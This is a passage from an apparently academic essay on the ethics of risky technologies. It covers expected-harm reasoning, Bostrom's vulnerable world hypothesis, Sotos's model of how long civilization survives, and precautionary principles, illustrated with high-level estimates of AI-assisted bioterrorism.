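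Competition makes it hard for a single company to keep a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that fixed standards could hold back a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, while standards that move with the market allow "risk creep". Many companies have kept the option to adjust their standards. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

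The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues doubt that criminals can always switch easily. Criminals may not know what the rival's model can do, may find it harder to use, or may achieve more with both models than with either alone. Accidents are different because they tend to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models, whichever company released one first.

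Even if the switch were easy, assigning responsibility would still be a problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No company could have saved the worker by taking precautions alone, since the other four were careless too, so each company's marginal contribution to the death is zero. Yet together they killed the worker, and some courts would hold all five liable. Someone who weighs expected harm can accept that verdict by asking what rule all five companies should follow, since a rule requiring precautions at every mine would have saved the worker.

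### Who bears the risk

Adding up harms correctly still leaves out who suffers them. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only qualified repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas outside, exposing each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so expected value favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and violate his rights.

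A less dramatic case is a polluting factory whose benefits to the whole country outweigh the harm to health. The neighbours bear all the health risks but get only a small share of the benefits. If everyone's gains and losses are simply added together, this counts as no worse than an arrangement in which the people who bear the risks also get the benefits.

Hansson also questions the usual argument for maximising expected value, which is that it gives the best results in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, they will save about 100 lives a year, because there are enough accidents for chance to even out. Chance would not even out with a nuclear war. The usual argument is therefore weakest for the technologies that could do the most harm, though this alone doesn't show that another method would handle them better.

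If people instead had to consent to every risk others impose on them, any resident could forbid everyone else in town to drive. Hansson expects such a rule to create a "society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't help much either, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty.

Hansson's own proposal is that people may impose a risk on someone only if that person benefits from the wider arrangement of shared risks to which it belongs, and only if the arrangement is equitable. Under this rule, drivers may endanger one another because each gains from being allowed to drive. A woman may have to accept pollution from a factory whose products she never buys if people elsewhere accept pollution from the factories that supply her. The word "equitable" rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous jobs and is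 barely better off than it would be outside that society.

This changes what the seller of a dangerous technology has to show. Someone who never uses a DNA synthesis machine could still die in an epidemic that a customer started with one. The seller would have to show that this person also benefits, perhaps from vaccines, and that her share is fair, even if the benefits to other people are large.

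A defender of weighing expected harm can reply that unfairness is a harm and belongs in the calculation. One could give extra weight to risks that fall on people who gain little, or compensate those people. Hansson's rule also depends on estimates of risk and benefit, because without them nobody can tell whether a system works to a person's advantage.

This reply saves the method of weighing but concedes that expected harm is not the only thing to weigh. Somebody must then decide how many additional expected deaths to accept to spare one repairman, which is a version of Sandberg's difficulty with "commensurate". Unequal exposure may matter less for a pandemic that could reach everyone than it does beside the factory, but hardly anyone exposed to the risk of a pandemic will have agreed to it.

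## The view that one destructive user among many is enough

People who weigh expected harm can accept a dangerous technology if few would misuse it and many would benefit. But some writers think it helps little that misusers are rare if a single misuse could devastate the world. If enough people have such a technology, one of them will almost certainly misuse it, however well the others behave, and the benefits will be lost too. Bostrom has made the fullest case for this view.

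### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or have both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

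The easy bomb made from glass, metal and a battery is an imaginary black ball, and a government could do little about it. It might close every university physics department, but the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. It could ban glass, but pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, and the police may execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. Both versions differ from the real 1930s only in how easy the bomb is to make, and the people in them are no more violent.

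Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when nearly everyone condemns the act, which is why murders still happen in well-run countries. Second, states have no reliable way to solve global problems that require them to cooperate. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of these actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would be willing to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

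Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the damage would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies, including far more surveillance.

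Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should feel confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards bombs that are easy to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rival view that humanity is extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent.

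A safe record so far is also weak evidence of future safety. Nielsen imagines a planet with sands of magnesium and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires but not burning magnesium. Its inhabitants, who would never have seen a fire, might learn a great deal of chemistry before discovering that an intense spark and a little oxygen could set deserts alight. Nielsen hasn't worked out the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how people could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it.

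### Ease and destructiveness

The kind of dangerous technology that matters most for misuse is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. It is so destructive and so easy to use that, in a world with limited preventive policing and global governance, the few people who would want to destroy civilization will very probably devastate it.

A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive, as two of Bostrom's examples show. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorists would be more dangerous than they are now, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team needs a year to make a germ that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom expects civilization would probably last only a few years, because one successful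 team anywhere would be enough to end it.

The original easy bomb is at the other extreme. One person would struggle to build hundreds of bombs and get them to hundreds of cities before the police noticed, but hundreds of people could each destroy one city without coordinating. If all eight billion people could make such a bomb and one in a million did so each year, there would be about 8,000 attacks a year, and chance would hardly change the number. If only a million people could make the bomb, there would be about one attack a year, which would be terrible but far short of devastation. Bio-doom needs only one willing team, but a weapon that destroys one city has to be available to a great many people before it threatens civilization.

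In Bostrom's other types of vulnerability, disaster could come from ordinary self-interest or an honest mistake rather than the unusual motives of a few people. Powerful states might gain from striking first (Type-2a), a great many people might each gain from a slightly harmful act such as burning fuel (Type-2b), or an experiment might carry a disastrous risk that nobody had noticed (Type-0). Screening out malicious individuals would do little in these cases.

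### The chance that somebody misuses it

Suppose that *N* people hold a technology and that each has a probability *p* of misusing it in a given year, whatever the others do. One holder gets through the year without misusing it with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one person misuses it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a million people hold the technology and each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year is 63 per cent. The average is one misuse a year, but 37 per cent of years have none and 26 per cent have two or more. Over ten years, the chance of at least one misuse is above 99.99 per cent.

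For the yearly risk to fall to 1 per cent, each holder's yearly chance of using the technology destructively would have to drop from one in a million to one in a hundred million. It is hard to imagine a background check that could tell these two kinds of holder apart.

The same formula applies to people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Suppose that ten laboratories have the recipe for a dangerous virus, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. *An Overview of Catastrophic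 AI Risks* (2023) applies both arguments to AI. One malicious person can be enough when many people have access to a dangerous capability, and the least cautious group may decide for everybody when many groups could release such a capability.

### How long civilization would last

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. In his model, *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization with a single use, and *P* is the probability that each of them will use it in a given year.

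The chance of surviving one year is (1 − *P*)^*E*, so the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*). The median survival time is the value of *y* at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives *y* = ln(0.5) / (*E* × ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is very close to −*P*, and ln(0.5) is about −0.7. The two minus signs cancel, which leaves

median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (*E* × *P*)

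To estimate *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed 1,555,661 different author names, of which 179,765 appeared on at least five articles. He uses the count as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit a civilization-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one, and doesn't suggest that all of them could end civilization now.

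With 179,765 holders, the median survival time is about 4 years if *P* is one in a million and about 3,900 years if *P* is one in a billion. The table gives these and other results from the formula, with a group of 1,000 holders for comparison.

| Number of holders | *P* = 1 in a million | *P* = 1 in 10 million | *P* = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 years | 6,900 years | 690,000 years |
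| 179,765 | 4 years | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1,555,661 | 5 months | 4.5 years | 450 years |

Sotos could count authors, but he had no comparable data for *P*, and a thousandfold change in *P* changes the median lifetime a thousandfold. The early risk can also be serious even when the median is long. With 179,765 holders and a *P* of one in a billion, civilization has a 1 per cent chance of ending within 56 years.

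The model can also be used to answer the argument that the benefits of wide release justify it. The average survival time is about 1 / (*E* × *P*), so total use before the catastrophe averages about 1 / *P* holder-years, however many holders there are. If *P* is one in a million, a million holders get about one year of use on average, and a thousand holders get about a thousand years. If the benefits are proportional to use, a wider release brings both the benefits and the catastrophe forward without increasing the total benefit. Someone who weighs expected harm could then oppose the release without any special rule about catastrophes.

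But a formula of this kind predicts eventual disaster for any technology with a fixed risk above zero, even if only two people hold it. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Their *P* would have to be below about one in 2,900 for the median survival time to exceed a thousand years. An argument against wide release therefore has to give a reason to expect misuse soon, before people can change the odds, and not just eventually.

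### Holders who differ from one another

Sotos assumes that *P* is the same for every holder and never changes, and that holders act independently. All three assumptions are false, but some matter more than others.

Small differences between individuals hardly affect the result. If half of a million holders had a *P* of two in a million and the other half would never misuse the technology, the yearly chance of a misuse would still be 63 per cent. But an extreme individual matters much more. Sotos gives the example of someone who acquires the technology to end civilization, so their *P* is 1. If the rest of the million holders are harmless, the average *P* is still one in a million, but civilization has no chance of surviving the year.

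Sotos concludes that any spread of values around an average *P* makes survival less likely, and that his figures are therefore a best case. This holds when *P* differs between holders, but not when they share a single value that is uncertain. Suppose all 179,765 authors have the same *P*, which is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The average is about one in two million, and with that value the formula gives civilization about a one-in-8,000 chance of surviving a century. The correct chance is about 49 per cent, because civilization almost certainly survives if the lower value is the true one. Someone who is very unsure about *P* should therefore be very unsure whether catastrophe is coming.

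*P* may also change as more people gain the capability. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the few people now able to release a plague are unusually unlikely to want to, because they tend to be disciplined and highly educated, with a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill. If so, *E* and *P* would rise together, and a *P* estimated from today's experts would be too low.

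*E* is unlikely to stay constant either, and this matters most when the median forecast is long. If the number of holders grows by 2 per cent a year, Sotos's adjustment for growth cuts the median of 3,900 years to about 220. The median of 4 years hardly changes, because the number of holders grows little in that time.

The chance of an attack changes if people act in groups rather than independently. Suppose a million holders belong to 10,000 sects of 100 members, and each sect acts as one, with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking each year. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Imitation raises the risk, but only after the first attack. Bostrom expects that the destruction of one city would give other people the idea. That would make the danger from easy-to-make bombs much worse, since it takes hundreds of them to devastate civilization, but it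 makes no difference for a weapon that needs only one use.

People might also lower *P* deliberately. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of its members, and that resisting those regimes and ideologies would shrink the group.

Bostrom thinks even halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, and the number required is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is about 8 per cent of the cases in which 8,000 attackers would have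 been enough.

In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving *P* doubles the median survival time. An increase from 4 years to 8 helps little, but an increase from 3,900 years to 7,700 halves the risk over the next century, from 1.8 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Ćirković's proposal is therefore most useful where the danger is already fairly low.

### Attacks that fail or fall short

Sotos also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in five succeeded, the median survival time would be five times longer, so 4 years would become about 19. Each further obstacle multiplies the time again, so several modest obstacles can have a large combined effect.

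In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated each of these obstacles for individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimates cover how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, whether the authorities would stop them, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti put the number of capable people at about 89,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent.

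With a *P* of one in a million and certain success, Sotos's model would give 89,000 people a yearly chance of about 8.5 per cent, more than fifty times higher. Failed attacks account for a factor of five, because Righetti expected only about 20 per cent of attacks to become epidemics. The rest comes mainly from lower estimates of how many people would try, so *P* again has the largest effect.

Righetti also estimated what would happen if future AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the number of capable people would rise to about 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6 per cent.

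These estimates support part of the argument, since giving more people the capability makes an epidemic more likely even though hardly any of them would try to cause one. But Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. It would take nearly 500 of them to kill 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. One attacker may therefore be able to cause a terrible epidemic without coming close to devastating civilization. The two possibilities call for different arguments, and an ordinary calculation of expected harm is adequate for the epidemic.

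A model's results can change drastically depending on which outcome it measures. Sotos built on an earlier model by J. Cooper, who imagined ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. That implies about a thousand attacks a year at first, so the first would probably come within a day. That attack would devastate civilization by Bostrom's standard, but Cooper counted civilization as surviving until fewer than 4,000 people were left, so he found that it lasted 8,000 years on average.

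### Defences

Sotos includes defence in *E* rather than giving it a separate term. *E* counts only people whose attack would get past existing defences, so a perfect defence would reduce *E* to zero and remove the danger.

Sotos doubts that this could last. Each new kind of attack may need its own defence, so civilization could be exposed to one after another. A vaccine can stop an outbreak only if somebody detects it, makes perhaps billions of doses and delivers them before the disease takes hold, and if governments decide correctly and in time. Amodei adds that germs spread by themselves, while people have to organise every part of the response. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders might keep pace.

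Defence still affects how long a capability should stay restricted. Nielsen observes that fire is much less dangerous where there are fire engines and materials that don't burn easily, and that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. A recipe that is a black ball in one decade could therefore be a manageable danger in another. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, but warns that some weapons may never have an adequate defence.

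This favours delaying a technology's release over rejecting it permanently, provided a defence is possible. Sotos suggests comparing the time needed to develop the defence with the time until the risk of catastrophe reaches 1 per cent. With 10,000 holders and a *P* of one in ten million, the risk reaches 1 per cent after ten years, although the median survival time is about 700 years.

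## The view that no one may risk everyone's survival

Sotos calculates how long it would take for the risk of catastrophe to reach 1 per cent, but his arithmetic can't show whether 1 per cent is too much. People who weigh expected harm against benefits would accept that risk if the benefit were large enough. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to weigh the two when everyone's survival is at stake, because no benefit can justify the risk.

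### Jonas's ban

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave this view its best-known form in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He had already argued in an essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, that modern technology lets people act in ways for which traditional ethics has no precedent. Earlier moralists could assume that there would be human beings in the future. Jonas thought that once people could wipe out their own species, they acquired a duty to see that it survived.

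*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes Jonas's central prohibition, that nobody may make "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" a stake in a gamble. This rules out risking everyone's death. It also rules out risking a change that would leave people alive but no longer recognisably human, which Jonas feared from some kinds of biotechnology.

Jonas combines the ban with a rule that when there are equally good grounds for expecting disaster and for hope, people should act on the forecast of disaster. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that this is a rule about what to do, not what to believe. He compares it to a doctor's choice between two drugs for acne. The milder drug will relieve the acne without curing it. The stronger one has a 90 per cent chance of curing it and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. The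 doctor can believe that the stronger drug would probably give the better result and still be right to prescribe the milder one.

An expected-harm calculation would also favour the milder drug. Jonas goes further, because his ban applies however much good the gamble might do. He gives priority to forecasts of harm because the stakes are enormous and people are poor at predicting the effects of their inventions. He also thinks that people seldom feel afraid on behalf of the unborn, and so have a duty to cultivate that fear by imagining what could go wrong. But he excludes "mere fearful fantasies" and wants scientists to supply the forecasts.

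The ban needs a reason why humanity must continue. According to Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, Jonas starts from the fact that every living thing strives to stay alive, and concludes that existence has a value in nature that doesn't depend on human opinion. Only human beings can take responsibility for protecting this value, so humanity must continue. Jonas's model for this responsibility is a parent's care for a child, which expects nothing in return. Chernilo finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in this direct appeal to nature. Striving to stay alive can't be enough to create a duty of protection, since plague bacteria also strive to stay alive and nobody has a duty to help them.

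Someone can reject this argument and still think it would be terrible to kill everyone. But without the argument, it is harder to explain why killing everyone would be a different kind of wrong from eight billion murders, so that no amount of good could outweigh even a small risk of it.

### Rights and the size of a risk

Individual rights might support the ban without Jonas's philosophy of nature. The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a strict theory of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that each person has only one life, and that benefits to other people cannot make up for taking it. On this view, if a project were certain to kill an innocent bystander, its benefits to everyone else would not justify it.

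The difficulty begins when the death is only possible. Like Hansson, Steigleder (2012) points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against being put at risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom. And if a dangerous experiment goes well, nobody has been hurt, so it isn't obvious whose rights it violated. The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein answers that a risk is itself a harm. Stephen Perry, another legal theorist, disagrees because he thinks probabilities reflect the limits of people's knowledge. If a quarter of workers exposed to a toxin fall ill, each worker either had the susceptibility all along or didn't. But Perry thinks risks can violate rights, because people have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in escaping it.

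Nozick asks how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it stops violating a person's rights. He considers a limit that falls as the harm grows. Suppose that nobody may impose an expected loss of $10 or more on someone else, and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Then a 1 per cent chance of doing $1,000 of damage and a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody would both be just too high.

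The limit is hard to set. If it is the smallest loss that would violate someone's rights if it were certain, then it is a penny, because Nozick's tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Nobody could then impose a one-in-a-billion chance of death, which would rule out much of ordinary life. Any other figure looks arbitrary, and Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for a theory of natural rights to draw the line.

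His sliding limit also gives no special weight to the death of everyone, because it measures the expected harm to each person separately. Suppose one experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single bystander, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is close to zero in the first case and 8,000 in the second. But the bystander faces the same risk in both, and if rights protect people one at a time, she has no stronger complaint about the experiment that could kill everyone else too. A defender of the ban therefore has to appeal to something in addition to individual rights.

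### General fear

Nozick also argues that because acts such as assault cause fear, the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting them, even if every actual victim would get full compensation. He imagines someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks the neighbour did well out of it. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised to pay him $2,000 if he did, he would spend the month jumping at noises. A system that allowed assaults in return for payment would frighten many people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them for their fear.

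The argument is about the effects of allowing a type of act as well as the effects of each act, so it applies well to weapons of mass destruction. If the law let private citizens keep stocks of plague, their neighbours would have good reason to be afraid even in years when nobody released any.

Fear is an unreliable guide to danger, though. People can't fear an experiment they have never heard of, and Nozick wonders whether people who grew up among frequent random attacks would learn to tolerate them. The argument from fear also doesn't cover his case of a man who punishes those he believes have wronged him, but decides who is guilty by an unreliable method such as reading tea leaves. If the man did this only once every ten years, it would cause no general alarm, yet Nozick thinks others may still stop him.

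Many activities that each carry a small risk can together create a risk that frightens people, even if none of them would alone. Nozick thinks it would be too strict to ban them all, since some could continue safely. Society might allow mining and railways because they are valuable, and forbid forcing people to play Russian roulette with a gun that has very many chambers, even though the roulette is no riskier to a passer-by. But this means choosing among risks by their benefits, which Jonas's ban rules out when humanity is at stake.

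### Consent and compensation

Nozick sees two ways to pay for the risks of an activity that isn't forbidden outright. The people who carry it out could compensate only those they harm, or they could compensate everyone they put at risk.

Paying only the victims is already difficult when a victim dies. Nozick suggests paying the victim's estate and letting people sell the right to that payment while they are alive. A company would buy many of these rights and collect on the few that came due. But extinction would leave no estate or company to collect the money, so a right to compensation for extinction would be worth nothing today, however much money somebody had set aside.

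Paying everyone in advance is at least possible. If people would accept $10 each for a one-in-a-million chance of death, a project that put all eight billion at that risk would owe $80 billion. Most people would probably want more than $10, however, because the same disaster would kill their children. Nozick thinks only negotiation can accurately determine a fair price, and some people would refuse at any price. Giving each of them a veto would lead to Hansson's society of stalemates, but without a veto, the payment would not show that they had agreed.

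Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, much as Hansson's drivers do. Such an agreement works badly for a technology that only a few laboratories hold, since most people could never impose the risk. Nozick adds that children who die from such risks never grow up to impose any in return. Later generations couldn't take part in the agreement, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be wronged by never being born.

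Supporters of a ban may also owe compensation to the careful users it restricts, even if the ban is justified. Nozick gives the example of a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anybody. He thinks that if others forbid her to drive for their own safety, they must compensate her for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. In his view, they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who loses his most profitable process but has other ways to earn a living. By this standard, a company that has to give up one dangerous product among many has no claim to compensation, but a patient who loses the only treatment for her disease might have a strong one.

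Nozick's theory is harder to apply to a release than to an experiment. He considers the principle that nobody may prohibit an act that causes harm only if someone later decides to do wrong. He notes that this would protect someone who published the plans of banks' alarm systems, and it would equally protect someone who published the recipe for a plague. He leaves open whether to make an exception for acts that could only be meant to help wrongdoers. Even with that exception, an honest scientist could publish the recipe for the sake of research. To forbid this, a defender of the ban has to count the release itself as risking other people's lives, whatever the recipients later choose to do.

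### Precaution without reliable probabilities

Other writers defend special caution without claiming that extinction violates anyone's rights. They start from the premise that it is hard to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), builds on a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following maximin everywhere would be absurd, because nobody would cross a road to collect a prize if crossing could kill them. Gardiner borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to limit when the rule applies. The people deciding must have no reliable information about probabilities, they must care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner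 adds that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

Gardiner's condition about gains often determines whether his principle justifies giving up a technology. Giving up DNA synthesis would mean losing vaccines and medicines that people care about a great deal, so the principle would not justify it. If Bostrom's few monitored providers could supply nearly everything that honest researchers need, though, the extra convenience of privately owning a synthesis machine might be small enough to give up.

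The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a looser principle in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He thinks governments should take special precautions when the worst outcome would be catastrophic, even if they can't assign it a reliable probability. They should still consider what the precautions would cost, look for the cheapest ones that work, and check whether they create dangers of their own. Part of his reasoning is that people tend to underestimate the expected harm from rare disasters, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only later generations.

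Sunstein's principle is more practical than Jonas's ban, but it gives less guidance in hard cases. A government following it must consider the cost of each precaution, so it still weighs benefits against risks, with extra weight on the worst case. Gardiner comes closer to replacing this approach, because under his conditions the chance of a larger gain no longer counts.

### The argument from ruin

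Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and his colleagues give a different reason for caution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They distinguish between losses that people can recover from and losses that they can't, which they call ruin. Like Hansson, they point out that good and bad luck can't even out after ruin.

Suppose a gambler stakes all her money on every bet, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling it and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. Each bet is favourable, and after ten bets the average result is about six times her original stake. But she has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. The average is high because the few gamblers who win all ten bets end up with 1,024 times what they started with.

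Similarly, a civilization that ran a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving any one year, which might look acceptable in return for a large benefit. But its chance of surviving a century would be 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 500 years would be under 1 per cent. Taleb and his colleagues conclude that when an action might cause ruin on a global scale, its proponents should have to show with near scientific certainty that it is safe.

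They apply this only to harm that can spread through a whole system. In their view, genetically modified crops qualify and nuclear power does not, because the damage from a reactor would be more limited and is better understood. Rendall notes that Jonas counted reactors among the apocalyptic threats. Defenders of extreme caution can therefore disagree about which technologies call for it, and the disagreement is mostly about facts.

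The argument shows that a risk of extinction should not be allowed to continue year after year, but not that nobody should ever take one. A single 1 per cent risk leaves a 99 per cent chance of survival. Even a repeated risk need not end in extinction if it shrinks fast enough. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the chance of escaping it for ever would be about 82 per cent. Much therefore depends on whether people can reduce a danger after accepting it, which may be impossible once a recipe has been published.

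### When every option could end in catastrophe

Critics of the precautionary principle, including Sunstein, object that a strict version forbids everything, because doing nothing is risky too. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist governments to power, which might start a nuclear war. A ban on any action that could lead to catastrophe would then prohibit both cutting emissions and continuing them.

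Jonas's own book contains a version of this problem. He considered whether people might need a benevolent tyranny, or even a campaign of deception, to make them live within nature's limits. Dinneen reads these remarks as warnings, meant to persuade people to change willingly while they still can. If the remarks are taken at face value, though, the two halves of the ban conflict, because a tyranny might protect humanity's existence while putting its essence at risk.

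Refusing every gamble could also make survival less likely. Suppose existing diseases and weapons carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and a new vaccine technology would remove that risk, but developing it carries a one-time 1 per cent risk of causing extinction. Humanity would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next century if people developed the technology, and about a 90 per cent chance if they refused. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the technology, even though developing it risks everyone's lives.

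A defender of the ban can answer by revising it slightly, to say that people should make the total chance of extinction as small as they can, counting the risks of restraint as well as those of action. This avoids the contradiction and keeps the idea that ordinary benefits don't justify a larger risk. But the revised rule is less simple than the original ban, because someone must now estimate and compare probabilities, which Jonas thought people do badly.

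### Tiny probabilities

Once probabilities count, very small ones can outweigh large, certain harms. Suppose humanity could have ten thousand trillion descendants if it survives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten million lives. Anyone who accepts this calculation should let a million people die rather than take that risk, even if the estimate is little more than a guess.

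If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, options that all carry some risk of it can't be ranked by expected loss. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so every option has the same infinite expected loss. Rendall compares treating extinction this way with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. Rendall avoids the problem by treating the loss from extinction as enormous but finite, so that a more likely catastrophe counts for more than a less likely one.

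He would also restrict the ban to dangers with a credible mechanism. Scientists can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous, but nobody has a comparable account of how cutting emissions would lead to nuclear war. For most actions, there is no more reason to fear acting than not acting, since the far-fetched stories on each side roughly cancel out.

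The chances that an act will destroy the world and that it will save it may not cancel exactly. Rendall considers the possibility that television broadcasts will attract visitors from space, who could destroy the earth or save it. If destruction seemed even slightly more likely, a strict rule might require everyone to stop broadcasting. Still, Rendall thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to take seriously the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if it was only about three in a million.

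Compton's worry had a mechanism that physicists could study before the first test, whereas the worry about alien visitors has no similar mechanism to investigate. The main advantage of asking for a mechanism is that people can check it and drop the precaution if the danger turns out to be unreal. But this requirement offers no protection against dangers nobody understands yet. The inhabitants of Nielsen's magnesium planet, for example, would have had no theory of fire with which to predict the danger of the first spark.

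Another reply is to ignore any risk below a minimum probability, such as one in a billion. This stops wild guesses from dominating every decision, but any particular minimum is hard to defend, and someone could evade it by dividing a dangerous programme into many small projects. It also requires an estimate of the probability, which is often unavailable for the dangers that worry Gardiner and Sunstein. A minimum is therefore most useful when it applies to a whole programme whose risk scientists can calculate. For other risks, a better test is whether there is a credible mechanism by which the harm could occur.

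Rendall thinks the ban can be justified by its consequences, a conclusion Jonas might not have welcomed. In his view, people tempted by a large benefit are likely to take such gambles too lightly, so a rule gives better results than a fresh calculation each time. In that form the ban is a policy threshold, which someone who weighs expected harm could also adopt. But if everyone agreed that the calculation was sound and that the benefit outweighed a small risk of extinction, Rendall's reasons for the rule would no longer apply, while Jonas would still refuse the gamble.

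## The view that some weapons are wrong to possess

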